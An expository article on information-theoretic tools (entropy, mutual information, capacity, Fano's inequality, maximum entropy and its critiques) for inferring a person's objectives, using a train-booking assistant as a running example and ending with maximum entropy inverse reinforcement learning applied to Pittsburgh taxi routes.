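# Information-theoretic tools for modelling uncertainty about human objectives in machine learning

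## What information theory measures when the objective is unknown

Information theory is the branch of mathematics that measures uncertainty and how much of it an observation removes. Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, founded it in 1948 to work out how fast a noisy line can carry messages. Statisticians and machine learning researchers have since adopted its measures for inferring hidden quantities from imperfect evidence. One such quantity is what a person wants from a machine built to act on their behalf. The machine never observes this directly and receives only noisy evidence, such as what the person does or which of two options they pick.

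Suppose an assistant books train journeys for a traveller. Its designers have four theories of what the traveller cares about: a low price, a short journey, good scenery or a quiet carriage. They have no reason to favour any of these theories, so the assistant starts with a probability of one quarter on each.

Each of the four theories is a reward function, a rule that scores each situation or outcome by how much the person wants it. A complete route, with every train and change, is a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, such as a 90% chance of taking the express when it is at the platform. Researchers usually model such step-by-step choices as a Markov decision process (MDP), which specifies the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and the rewards. If the reward function is known,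 booking well is a planning problem of finding the policy with the highest expected total reward.

When the reward function is unknown, researchers have to learn it from people. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reverses the planning problem by inferring a reward function that would account for observed behaviour. Pairwise comparison is a more direct method, in which researchers show a person two outcomes and ask which they prefer. Chatbot developers use these comparisons in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect many human judgements between pairs of outputs, fit a reward model (a network trained to predict which outputs people prefer) and then train the chatbot to score well on it.

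These methods often end with a single best-fitting reward function. An assistant that keeps probabilities over several candidate reward functions can also compare its remaining uncertainty with the amount one more question would remove.

The definitions needed for that comparison are standard. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, introduced entropy and conditional entropy in section 6 and the capacity of a noisy channel in section 12. The usual textbook is *Elements of Information Theory* by Thomas Cover and Joy Thomas. Chapter 2 covers entropy, KL divergence, mutual information, the data processing inequality and Fano's inequality, and chapter 7 of the second edition covers capacity. MacKay (2003), in *Information Theory, Inference and Learning Algorithms*, teaches the subject alongside statistical inference, with entropy in chapter 2, mutual information in chapter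 8 and noisy channels in chapters 9 and 10. Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), in *Information Theory*, write with statistical learning in mind, and cover entropy in chapter 1, KL divergence in chapter 2, mutual information and the data processing and Fano inequalities in chapter 3, and capacity in chapter 19.

The formulas use the natural logarithm, ln, so they give information in nats. Dividing by ln 2 ≈ 0.693 converts nats to bits, the unit used in the worked numbers.

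### Entropy

The entropy of a random quantity X is the average number of bits needed to report its outcome:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x)

The entropy of the traveller's four equally likely objectives is ln 4 ≈ 1.386 nats, or 2 bits. Two yes-or-no questions with reliable answers would therefore be enough to identify the traveller's objective.

Suppose instead that the designers had reason to give price a probability of one half, speed one quarter, and scenery and quiet one eighth each. The entropy falls to 1.75 bits. The assistant could ask "Is it price?", then "Is it speed?", then "Is it scenery?", stopping at the first yes, and would need 1.75 questions on average. Polyanskiy and Wu use these same probabilities to explain what entropy means in practice. In general, the smallest average number of reliably answered yes-or-no questions needed to identify the outcome lies between the entropy in bits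 and the entropy plus one. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely.

Entropy depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes, not on what the outcomes are. Shannon intended this, and called the meaning of messages "irrelevant to the engineering problem", since a telegraph line has to carry any message equally well. The omission matters more for an assistant. Its uncertainty about which of four seats in the same carriage a traveller wants can amount to 2 bits, and so can its uncertainty about which of four objectives the traveller has, even if each objective would require a completely different route. Entropy therefore measures how much the assistant has left to learn, but not how harmful a wrong guess would be.

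### What one answer removes

The assistant now shows the traveller two itineraries. Itinerary A is cheap and fast, and itinerary B is scenic and quiet. A traveller who cares about price or speed should pick A, and one who cares about scenery or quiet should pick B. People slip, though, and this traveller picks the itinerary that suits their objective only 73% of the time. (The softmax choice rule, a common model of human choice, gives this rate when the better option is ahead by 1/β, where β measures how reliably the person chooses.)

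Say the traveller picks A. Bayes' rule raises price and speed to a probability of 0.365 each and lowers scenery and quiet to 0.135 each. The entropy of the new distribution is 1.84 bits. If the traveller had picked B, the probabilities would be the mirror image and the entropy would again be 1.84 bits. The average entropy left in X after someone observes Y is the conditional entropy:

H(X|Y) = Σ p(y) H(X|Y = y)

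The averaging in this formula matters because a single answer can leave the assistant less sure than before. If the assistant repeats the question to be safe and the traveller picks B this time, the two answers cancel, the probability of each objective returns to one quarter, and the entropy rises from 1.84 bits to 2. Before the second answer arrives, however, there is a 61% chance of another A, and the average entropy over both possible answers is 1.72 bits. Polyanskiy and Wu prove that an observation never raises entropy on average.

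Mutual information is the average reduction:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

The first comparison conveys 2 − 1.84 = 0.16 bits, even though its answer is right almost three times in four. Shannon explained why accuracy overstates information, using a line that sends 1,000 binary digits a second and gets 1% of them wrong. The line transmits 919 bits a second rather than 990, because the receiver does not know which digits are wrong, and that uncertainty removes 0.081 bits per digit. Subtracting only the wrong digits would give 500 bits a second for a line with 50% errors, when flipping a coin at the receiving end would do just as well.

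A related measure compares two probability distributions directly. The KL divergence of P from a reference distribution Q is

D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x)/q(x)]

The KL divergence of P from Q is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. If P is the assistant's distribution after the answer A and Q is its distribution before, the divergence is 0.16 bits. This matches the mutual information because mutual information is the average KL divergence of the updated distribution from the original one.

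KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense, since swapping P and Q changes it (here, to 0.17 bits). It can also be infinite. Polyanskiy and Wu give the example of a fair coin and a trick coin that always lands heads. Seven heads in a row make the trick coin very likely but not certain, while a single tail rules it out. The divergence is therefore infinite when the tosses come from the fair coin, and 1 bit per toss when they come from the trick coin.

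The infinite case can arise in practice if, for example, the traveller uses a wheelchair and cares most about step-free stations, an objective the designers never listed. The assistant's distribution gives that objective probability zero, and under Bayes' rule no sequence of answers can raise it. The entropy of the distribution may still fall towards zero as the assistant becomes confident in "quiet carriage", so low entropy does not show that the assistant has identified the right objective.

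Most realistic reward functions also have continuous parameters, such as how many euros an hour of travel time is worth. The sum in the entropy formula then becomes an integral, called differential entropy, which can be negative and depends on the units. Restating the value of an hour in cents instead of euros adds log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits, although the uncertainty about that value has not changed. Mutual information does not depend on the units, because relabelling either quantity one-to-one leaves it unchanged. If the assistant's prior over the value of an hour is normal, and the traveller reports that value with normal noise of the same variance, the report conveys half a bit whether the value is in euros or cents.

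### At least thirteen answers

In information theory a channel is any probabilistic link from an input to an output. The channel's capacity is the largest mutual information between the two, over all ways of choosing the input:

C = max over p(x) of I(X;Y)

A two-way answer that comes out wrong with probability δ, whichever option is right, has capacity

C = ln 2 − h(δ), where h(δ) = −δ ln δ − (1−δ) ln(1−δ)

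With δ = 0.27, the maximum is 1 − 0.84 = 0.16 bits. An answer conveys this much only if both options are equally likely beforehand to be the right one. The choice between A and B meets this condition because two of the four objectives favour each option. A comparison in which price favours one option and the other three objectives favour the other conveys only 0.12 bits at the same δ.

Mutual information adds up along a series of answers. By the chain rule,

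I(X;Y₁,…,Yₙ) = Σ I(X;Yₖ|Y₁,…,Yₖ₋₁) ≤ nC

where each term is what answer k adds to the answers before it. No term can exceed C, even if the assistant chooses each question in the light of earlier answers, provided that the traveller's slips are independent of one another. The assistant starts with 2 bits of doubt and can remove at most 0.16 bits per answer (0.1585 before rounding). Since 2/0.1585 ≈ 12.6, removing all doubt takes at least 13 answers. Polyanskiy and Wu give the general condition: sending k symbols of entropy H reliably through n uses of a channel requires kH ≤ nC.

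Thirteen questions is a lower bound, and the number needed in practice is higher. Four objectives can be divided into two pairs in three ways. If the assistant spreads 13 questions over these divisions as evenly as possible, its best guess at the end is still wrong about 17% of the time. Any answer might be a slip, so no finite number of answers reduces the entropy to zero. Shannon proved that a sender can get as close as desired to error-free transmission at any rate up to capacity, but the proof relies on encoding long messages with redundancy, which a traveller with one objective does not do when answering each question as it comes.

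Some writers on AI use "capacity" more loosely than Shannon did. Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, defines the "cognitive capacity" of human judges as the most information about their wants that can reach their judgements. Cao maximises over the permitted ways of judging and holds the distribution of wants fixed, so this capacity depends on what the population wants, as the paper acknowledges. Shannon maximises over the input distribution, so his capacity depends only on the channel.

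### Limits on processing and on guessing

Suppose that the traveller answers by telephone and a clerk types in the wrong itinerary one time in ten. The recorded answer now matches the traveller's objective only 68% of the time, and it conveys 0.10 bits instead of 0.16. This is an instance of the data processing inequality. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

No later step can add information about the source. The limit is tighter for a binary record with error rate δ, which preserves at most a fraction (1−2δ)² of the information. For the clerk, δ = 0.1, so the limit is 64% of 0.16, which is the 0.10 just calculated.

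Processing the answers does not always lose information. An assistant that stores only the number of As and Bs for each comparison, and discards their order, keeps all the information in the answers about the objective. Statisticians call such a summary sufficient.

The inequality also limits what repeating a question can reveal. Answers to the choice between A and B depend on the objective only through the pair it belongs to, and knowing the pair gives 1 bit of information. A million repetitions could establish that the traveller cares about either price or speed, but never which. Cao applies the same reasoning to human feedback in general, with a chain from what people want, to their internal judgement, to the signal they give. The learner cannot receive more information than the narrower of the two links lets through.

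Fano's inequality turns remaining entropy into a minimum error rate. If someone guesses X from Y among M possibilities and is wrong with probability Pₑ, then

H(X|Y) ≤ h(Pₑ) + Pₑ ln(M−1)

After five answers the assistant has removed at most 0.79 of its 2 bits of uncertainty, so at least 1.21 remain. Solving the inequality with M = 4 gives an error rate of at least 25%, regardless of which questions the assistant asked or how it combined the answers. Many papers use a simpler form for equally likely possibilities, Pₑ ≥ 1 − (I(X;Y) + ln 2)/ln M, which gives a lower bound of only 10% here. The simpler form is looser, which matters a great deal when M is 4 but little when M is in the thousands.

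Even the stronger figure is optimistic. Spreading five questions over the three pairings and decoding the answers optimally still leaves an error rate of 35%. Fano's inequality is most useful when nobody can enumerate all the strategies, because it applies to every one of them.

### Doubt about the reward and randomness in behaviour

Mutual information is symmetric, so there are two ways to compute it:

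I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

For the first comparison, the left-hand form is 2 − 1.84 and the right-hand form is 1 − 0.84, and both equal 0.16 bits. H(X) and H(X|Y) measure the machine's uncertainty about the reward function, while H(Y|X) measures randomness in behaviour, or how unpredictable the traveller's choice would be even to someone who knew their objective perfectly. Shannon made the same distinction in section 11 of his paper, where he described a noisy channel as having two statistical processes at work, "the source and the noise".

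Both quantities are entropies, and people call both "uncertainty", but they respond differently to data. Doubt about the reward shrinks as the traveller answers more well-chosen questions. Each answer still contains 0.84 bits of randomness after a thousand answers, because learning what the traveller wants does not make the traveller answer more carefully.

Developers usually train a reward model by minimising cross-entropy, which on average equals the entropy of the human answers plus the KL divergence of the true answer probabilities from the model's predictions. If people answer every comparison with 73% reliability, a perfect reward model still has a loss of 0.58 nats (0.84 bits) and predicts the recorded answer 73% of the time. Only the loss above 0.58 nats is due to errors in the model, so a developer cannot tell from a high loss alone whether the model is poor or the people are erratic.

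Confusing randomness in behaviour with uncertainty about the objective also leads to bad questions. If the assistant offers the traveller two itineraries with identical price, duration, scenery and noise, the choice is a coin toss. The answer has one bit of entropy, the most a two-way answer can have, but gives no information about the objective. An assistant that chose questions by how unpredictable their answers were would rank this one near the top. In the opposite case, a traveller who never makes mistakes behaves with no randomness, but the assistant still begins with the same 2 bits of uncertainty about the objective, which two well-chosen comparisons remove.

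Overestimating a person's reliability causes a different problem. Suppose the designers had assumed 95% reliability when the true figure was 73%. After one answer of A, the assistant would put 95% on price or speed, and its entropy would fall by 0.71 bits, although the answer provided only 0.16 bits of information. The assistant would have mistaken most of the randomness in the traveller's answers for evidence about what they want.

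The principle of maximum entropy is a general rule for choosing a probability distribution, so it can concern either uncertainty about the objective or randomness in behaviour, depending on the distribution it is applied to. Maximum entropy IRL applies it to a distribution over the person's trajectories, so the entropy in its name is randomness in behaviour. The same is true of the version that uses directed information (mutual information for sequences, counting only influence that runs forward in time). Standard maximum entropy IRL returns one reward function and no measure of uncertainty about it. The rationality parameter β in the softmax rule also sets only how random the behaviour is.

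Identifiability concerns the uncertainty about the reward that would remain even with unlimited data. Expected information gain also concerns uncertainty about the reward, and is the mutual information between the unknown reward and the answer to a question not yet asked. Computing it requires a model of the randomness in people's behaviour, so that this randomness can be subtracted from the total uncertainty about the answer. Capacity links the randomness to uncertainty about the reward, because randomness in people's answers limits how fast that uncertainty can fall.

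KL penalties in the training of AI systems measure how far the system's policy departs from a reference policy. Developers add them because the learned reward may be wrong, but the penalty does not estimate how wrong it is. Empowerment, the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to later states, can be calculated without a reward function.

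## The principle of maximum entropy

The booking assistant's designers had no reason to favour any of their four theories about the traveller, so they gave each a probability of one quarter. Choosing probabilities is harder when people know something about a quantity, but not enough to settle its distribution. Often they know an average. A railway, for example, may know the average fare its passengers pay but not how individual fares are spread around it. Many distributions share the same average, and the principle of maximum entropy is a rule for choosing one of them.

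The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957 that, among all the distributions that satisfy the known constraints, one should choose the one with the highest entropy. *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics* (Jaynes, 1957) showed that the standard formulas for a physical system in equilibrium follow from this rule. *Axiomatic Derivation of the Principle of Maximum Entropy* (Shore and Johnson, 1978) listed applications to traffic networks, queues and the stock market, and noted that the rule was still controversial.

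### A die that averages 4.5

Jaynes later illustrated the rule with a die that has been rolled many times. Only the average is known, and it is 4.5, where a fair die would average 3.5. Many distributions fit this average. For example, the die could land on 4 and 5 equally often, a distribution with an entropy of 1 bit, or on 1 in 30% of rolls and on 6 in the other 70%, a distribution with an entropy of 0.88 bits.

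To find the distribution with the highest entropy, let f(x) be the quantity whose average F is known (for the die, the number of spots). The problem is to maximise H(p) while keeping Σ p(x) = 1 and Σ p(x) f(x) = F. Lagrange's method attaches a multiplier to each constraint and adds both to the objective:

−Σ p(x) ln p(x) + α(Σ p(x) − 1) + θ(Σ p(x) f(x) − F)

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each p(x) is zero:

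−ln p(x) − 1 + α + θ f(x) = 0

Solving for p(x) and using the fact that probabilities sum to one gives

p(x) = exp(θ f(x)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ f(x))

Entropy is strictly concave, so this solution is the only maximum. The remaining step is to choose θ so that the average equals F. With several known averages, the exponent has one term for each.

For the die, θ ≈ 0.371, which makes each face about 1.45 times as probable as the face with one spot fewer:

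| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |

The entropy of this distribution is 2.33 bits, compared with 2.58 for a fair die.

### Trading value against departure from a reference

The exponential form also solves a problem in which nobody fixes an average. Suppose that each option x has a value V(x), and that a decision-maker wants a high expected value but pays a penalty for departing from a reference distribution q. With λ as the weight of the penalty, the aim is to maximise

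J(p) = Σ p(x) V(x) − λ D(p‖q)

The solution is

p\*(x) = q(x) exp(V(x)/λ) / Z, where Z = Σ q(x) exp(V(x)/λ)

The proof needs no calculus. Taking logarithms of the solution and rearranging gives V(x) = λ ln[p\*(x)/q(x)] + λ ln Z. Substituting this for V(x) in J(p), the terms in q cancel and leave

J(p) = λ ln Z − λ D(p‖p\*)

The last term vanishes only at p = p\*, so J is largest there and equals λ ln Z.

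Suppose the booking assistant's reference policy proposes the express 80% of the time and the scenic route 20%, and that the scenic route scores one point higher. With λ = 1, the best policy proposes the scenic route 40% of the time. With λ = 0.25 the share is 93%, and with λ = 10 it is 22%, close to the reference policy's 20%. A route that the reference policy never proposes keeps a probability of zero, however high its score.

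If q is uniform over n options, D(p‖q) = ln n − H(p), and the problem becomes maximising expected value plus λ times entropy. The solution is the softmax choice rule with β = 1/λ. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) derives this equivalence from axioms about choice. Maximum entropy IRL uses the same exponential form for whole trajectories, and developers of language models use the KL penalty to keep a model close to a reference model during training.

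The die also fits this pattern. A player who earns one point per spot and loses λ = 2.7 points per nat of KL divergence from a fair die would choose the six probabilities in the table. Jaynes's problem starts with the average and solves for θ, whereas the penalty problem starts with λ, which determines θ = 1/λ and therefore the average.

The penalty identity is a theorem about optimisation, so it holds whether or not maximum entropy is a sound rule of inference. Disputes about the rule concern whether the exponential distribution correctly describes what someone knows.

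### Least commitment

Jaynes argued that choosing any other distribution assumes too much. He called the maximum entropy distribution "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". The argument has three premises: that a distribution should agree with everything known and assume nothing more, that the constraints express everything known, and that entropy measures how much a distribution leaves open. A die that lands only on 4 and 5 can have the reported average, but that average doesn't justify ruling out the other faces.

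Shore and Johnson also describe Jaynes's counting argument, which shows that the maximum entropy distribution is the set of frequencies that can arise in the greatest number of ways. About 2⁹⁹⁵ sequences of 1,000 rolls are half 4s and half 5s, while about 2²³⁰⁵ have the frequencies in the table. This comparison gives every sequence equal weight, which is right only for a fair die, so it describes what a fair die would most likely have done if it had happened to average 4.5. Anyone who saw that average over 1,000 rolls should conclude that the die is loaded.

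A more general difficulty is that entropy depends on how people list the outcomes. With no constraints, the rule gives every listed outcome the same probability. If the train assistant's designers split "a short journey" into "an early arrival" and "little time on board", they have five theories instead of four, and the probability that the traveller cares about speed rises from one quarter to two fifths, although they have learned nothing.

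Continuous quantities have the same problem. Suppose the designers know only that the traveller values an hour at between 10 and 40 euros. Maximising differential entropy spreads the probability evenly over that range, which gives a one-third chance that the value is below 20 euros. The designers could instead have asked how many minutes a euro is worth to the traveller, which would be between 1.5 and 6. Spreading the probability evenly over that range gives a two-thirds chance that an hour is worth less than 20 euros.

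The usual reply is to maximise entropy relative to a reference distribution q, which means choosing the distribution with the smallest KL divergence from q that satisfies the constraints. Shore and Johnson credit this version to the statistician Solomon Kullback. Its solution is p(x) proportional to q(x) exp(θ f(x)), and a uniform q gives Jaynes's original rule. If the designers divide the reference probability of one quarter between the two theories about speed, the total stays at one quarter. KL divergence also stays the same when the designers switch from euros per hour to minutes per euro, provided that they convert q as well.

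This makes the answers consistent, but the designers still have to decide whether q should be uniform in euros or in minutes, and the principle does not determine that choice. The maximum entropy distribution is therefore noncommittal only relative to the chosen reference.

### Consistency

Shore and Johnson thought the argument from least commitment had a gap. Even if entropy is the only reasonable measure of uncertainty, it does not follow that inference should maximise it rather than some other function. They therefore set requirements for the method of inference itself, in work published in a journal in 1980.

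Shore and Johnson considered methods that take a reference distribution and constraints on expected values, and return the distribution that minimises some function. They proved that the function must be KL divergence, or one with the same minimum, if the method satisfies four axioms. The result must be unique, and it must not depend on the coordinates used. Given separate information about two independent systems, analysing them separately or together must give the same result. Information about a subset of the possible states must also give the same result whether one analyses that subset alone or as part of the whole. All four axioms rest on the idea that different ways of solving the same problem should agree.

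The axiom about independent systems rules out, for example, minimising the sum of the squared probabilities instead of maximising entropy. For the die that averages 4.5, this rule gives probabilities that rise in a straight line from 2.4% for a 1 to 31% for a 6. If we apply it to all 36 combinations of two such dice at once, it gives a double 1 a probability of exactly zero, although each die on its own can land on 1. Maximising entropy gives the double 1 a probability of 0.3%, which is the product of the probabilities it gives to a 1 on each die.

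The philosopher of physics Jos Uffink (1995), in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?*, argued that the uniqueness proofs are flawed or rest on unreasonably strong assumptions. He showed that a wider family of measures, the Rényi entropies, meets the reasonable part of the requirements. The Rényi entropy of order r is ln(Σ p(x)^r)/(1 − r), which approaches Shannon's entropy as r approaches 1. Jizba and Korbel (2019), in *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference*, also found that the Shore–Johnson axioms admit a one-parameter class of entropies.

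The sum-of-squares rule is equivalent to maximising the Rényi entropy of order 2. If we know that the two dice do not affect each other, we can add this as a constraint, and the rule then gives the same answer for the pair as for each die separately. It disagrees with maximising Shannon entropy only when we have no information about whether the dice are connected. Shore and Johnson's proof requires the assumption that inference should treat the dice as independent in that case.

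In *Entropic Inference*, the physicist Ariel Caticha (2012) defends the assumption on practical grounds. He argues that science would be impossible if nobody could study one part of the world without modelling the rest, so we should assume independence until we have information to the contrary. This is a good reason to adopt Shannon's entropy as a default, but it does not establish Shore and Johnson's claim that maximising anything else leads to logical inconsistency.

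### Guarding against the worst case

Another defence treats inference as a forecasting game. A forecaster announces a distribution q, the outcome x occurs, and the forecaster incurs a loss of −ln q(x), called log loss. The forecaster knows only that the true distribution has average F. Announcing the maximum entropy distribution minimises the worst-case expected loss. Flemming Topsøe published this result in 1979, and Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, extended it to other kinds of loss.

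A forecaster who announces p\*(x) = exp(θ f(x))/Z loses ln Z − θ f(x) on outcome x. The expected loss is therefore ln Z − θF under every distribution with average F, and it equals the entropy of p\*. If the forecaster announces any other distribution q, the true distribution could be p\*. The expected loss would then be the entropy of p\* plus D(p\*‖q), which is higher, so announcing p\* minimizes the worst-case expected loss.

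In the die example, a forecaster who announces the maximum entropy probabilities has an expected loss of 2.33 bits per roll, whatever the true probabilities are, as long as the average roll is 4.5. Announcing equal probabilities for all six faces gives an expected loss of 2.58 bits. The straight-line probabilities from the sum-of-squares rule give an expected loss of 2.80 bits if the die lands only on 1 and 6, and a forecaster who put all the probability on 4 and 5 would have an infinite loss the first time the die landed on 6.

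The defence depends on log loss being the right penalty. Grünwald and Dawid point to coding and repeated gambling as problems where it clearly is. They show that every loss function has its own version of entropy, and that under regularity conditions maximising it gives the safest decision for that loss. If a forecaster's penalty is the squared error of the announced probabilities, the safest announcement for the die is the straight-line distribution. Grünwald and Dawid do not advocate either maximum entropy or worst-case reasoning as a philosophy of inference, and they warn that worst-case reasoning has its own problems.

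The guarantee also depends on the average being correct. The forecaster's expected loss rises as the true average falls, and once the true average is below about 4.02, announcing the probabilities of a fair die would have given a lower one.

### When the average comes from data

People rarely know an expected value, so they usually set it equal to a sample average. Uffink (1996) called this step the constraint rule in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, and found Jaynes's argument for it unsatisfactory. He pointed out that other ways of turning data into constraints lead to very different probabilities.

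The maximum entropy calculation treats the die's average of 4.5 as exact, so it gives the same six probabilities whether that average came from 20 rolls or 2 million. With 20 rolls, the standard error would be about 0.34, and the true average could easily be 4 or 5.

Caticha agrees with the objection but regards it as a misuse of the method, since "Sample averages are experimental data" and expected values are not. His remedy is to keep the exponential form, treat θ as unknown and infer it from the data with Bayes' rule. If g(θ) is the prior density and f̄ is the average of n observations, the most probable θ satisfies

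F = f̄ + (1/n) · d ln g(θ)/dθ

The correction shrinks as n grows. Suppose the die came from a factory whose dice are nearly fair, so the prior for θ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. After 20 rolls averaging 4.5, the estimate of the true average is only 3.87, but after 2,000 rolls with the same average it is 4.48. Caticha notes that Jaynes left this correction out when he defended the constraint rule.

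The repair assumes that f is the right quantity to constrain. Someone who has the 20 rolls could instead constrain the average of their squares or cubes, and each choice gives a different exponential distribution. Caticha argues that f must be chosen using other knowledge, as physicists choose energy for a gas in equilibrium. He holds that without such knowledge, the method cannot be applied to data. This is a serious limitation when the data are about people, because nobody has a theory of human wants as well established as thermodynamics.

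Other papers place maximum entropy within ordinary probability theory. *Maximum-entropy from the probability calculus* (Porta Mana, 2017) derives it as an approximation to certain Bayesian models of repeated observations. *Bayesian Inference and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* (Foley and Scharfenaker, 2024) puts observations in the likelihood and uses knowledge of expected values to restrict the prior.

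### The conflict with Bayesian updating

Maximum entropy and Bayes' rule agree when someone learns that an event has occurred. Among the distributions that give the event a probability of one, the closest to the prior q in KL divergence is q conditioned on the event. The two methods can disagree when someone learns an expected value.

Maximising entropy can conflict with the rules of probability, a problem that Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony raised in 1971 and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld later took up. For a three-sided die about which nothing is known, maximising entropy gives each face a probability of one third. If someone then reveals that the die's true average is 2.5 or 1.5, the probability of face 2 falls to 27%, and every other average except 2 also lowers it. But under the rules of probability, today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities that might follow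 the announcement. One third satisfies this condition only if the die's average is certain to be 2, which nobody has any reason to believe.

Caticha replies that the argument mixes two states of knowledge. Averaging over the unknown mean makes sense only if the mean is known to be the relevant quantity for this die, which is itself information. Someone who knows nothing could just as well have relabelled the faces, and would then have concluded that the die is biased against a different one. This explains why face 2 has a probability below one third when the mean is known to matter. It does not fully answer the case of someone who starts with no information and then learns the mean. That person knows beforehand that learning the mean will almost certainly lower the probability of face 2, and should arguably lower it at once.

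*A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics* (Van Fraassen, 1981) gives the best-known counterexample. Judy Benjamin, a soldier, has been dropped somewhere in Red or Blue territory, each of which is divided into a Headquarters area and a Second Company area. She gives each of the four areas the same probability. Her duty officer then radios her that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the Headquarters area.

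Minimising KL divergence raises the probability of Blue from one half to 0.533, although many people think it should not change because the message seems to give Judy no information about whether she is in Red or Blue. Moving from even odds to 3 to 1 within Red has a KL divergence of 0.131 nats, which is weighted by the probability that she is in Red. By the penalty identity with λ = 1, the probability of Red is therefore multiplied by exp(−0.131) ≈ 0.877 before rescaling. Odds of 1 to 3 would have had the same effect, and any odds other than even would have made Blue more probable.

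Philosophers disagree about whether this is a mistake. Douven and Romeijn (2011), in *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem*, keep Blue at one half, using Richard Jeffrey's rule for updating on uncertain evidence. Their answer also minimises a KL divergence, but with the two distributions swapped. Lukits (2014), in *The principle of maximum entropy and a problem in probability kinematics*, argues that an intuitive approach to the case supports maximum entropy. According to McCutcheon (2019), in *Vasudevan on Judy Benjamin*, Anubav Vasudevan reads the maximum entropy answer as a form of charity, in which Judy assumes that her informant has left out nothing relevant.

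The disagreement is easier to judge in an extreme case, where the officer says that if Judy is in Red territory, she is certainly in the Headquarters area. If the officer has just received a report that no soldier is in Red's Second Company area, Bayes' rule eliminates one of the four equally likely quarters and raises the probability of Blue to two thirds. If the officer is instead reciting a standing order that any soldier dropped in Red lands near headquarters, the message would be equally likely wherever she was, and the probability of Blue should stay at one half. Minimising KL divergence gives two thirds in both cases, because it depends on the constraint and not on how the officer came to know it.

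## Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning

The principle of maximum entropy turns known averages into a probability distribution. These averages can come from a person's behaviour, such as how many miles of motorway a driver covers or how often a commuter changes trains. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) used such averages to infer a reward function from the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The method gives every possible route a probability that rises with the route's reward. It gives wrong results when chance affects the outcome of a choice, and Ziebart published a corrected version in 2010. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes the corrected version as the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning.

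### Matching averages

Suppose a traveller can commute by three routes. The canal and hill lines are direct, while the coast route requires one change of trains. The traveller takes the coast route on 155 of 1,000 commutes.

If the assistant assumes that the traveller always takes the best route, it learns very little from the journeys. A reward function that gives every route a value of zero fits the data, because it makes every choice optimal, but it would fit any other data equally well. The assumption also rules out the more natural idea that the traveller dislikes changing trains, because the 155 coast journeys would then have been mistakes. Even if the traveller never made mistakes, many reward functions would fit the data. Doubling all the rewards doesn't change which route is best, and neither does changing the reward of a place that the traveller would avoid anyway.

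Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng proposed a way around this problem in 2004. They assumed that the reward of a trajectory τ is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties such as its length or its number of changes:

R(τ) = θ·f(τ) = θ₁f₁(τ) + θ₂f₂(τ) + …

The average reward of a set of trajectories is θ multiplied by their average features. If the assistant books journeys with the same average features as the traveller's own, those journeys have the same average reward, whatever θ is. The assistant can therefore do as well as the traveller without knowing what the traveller wants, if the features include everything the traveller cares about.

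Many policies can match the same averages, however. If the only feature is the number of changes, the assistant must use the coast route 15.5% of the time, but it can divide the other journeys between the canal and hill lines in any proportion. Ziebart and colleagues proposed choosing the mixture with the highest entropy, which here splits those journeys evenly.

### The trajectory formula

The outcomes in this problem are whole trajectories, and the constraints are their average features. The exponential form from the principle of maximum entropy therefore gives

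P(τ) = exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ·f(τ′)) over all trajectories τ′

The multiplier on each constraint is the weight of that feature in the reward function, so the exponent is the reward of the trajectory. If a change of trains has a weight of −1, the three routes have rewards of 0, 0 and −1. Their exponentials are 1, 1 and 0.368, and dividing each by their sum, 2.368, gives probabilities of 42%, 42% and 16%. The coast journeys are now consistent with a dislike of changing trains, because the formula gives worse routes a lower probability but never zero.

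The weights have to come from the data. Under the formula, the average log-likelihood of the observed trajectories is

L(θ) = θ·f̄ − ln Z(θ)

where f̄ is their average feature vector. Differentiating ln Z gives the average features that the formula predicts, so the gradient is

∇L(θ) = f̄ − Σ P(τ) f(τ)

or observed minus expected feature counts. The likelihood is therefore highest when the two match. Maximising entropy subject to the constraints and maximising the likelihood of the exponential formula are the same problem.

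If the assistant starts with a weight of zero, it expects the traveller to change trains on a third of journeys. The observed share is 0.155, so the gradient is 0.155 − 0.333 = −0.178, and the assistant lowers the weight. It stops at about −1, where the expected share is also 0.155. Because L is concave, it has no other peak where the search could stop.

If a traveller never took the coast route, no finite weight would maximise the likelihood, which would keep rising as the weight fell towards minus infinity. Ziebart and colleagues noted that allowing for sampling error in the averages is equivalent to penalising large weights. If the expected share only has to come within one percentage point of the observed share, the fitted weight is −3.9.

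A road network has far too many routes to list, so the method works backwards from the destination, storing at each junction the sum of exponentiated rewards over all ways of finishing the trip. These sums give the probability of each turn. A forward pass then uses those probabilities to calculate how often a driver would use each road, which gives the expected features.

### Taxis in Pittsburgh

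Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS data from 25 Yellow Cab drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. They modelled the roads around Pittsburgh as an MDP with over 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 turns as actions. After discarding trips that were too short, too circular or too noisy, they trained the model on 20% of the remainder and tested it on 7,403 trips. The 22 features were miles by type of road, speed and number of lanes, and counts of each kind of turn.

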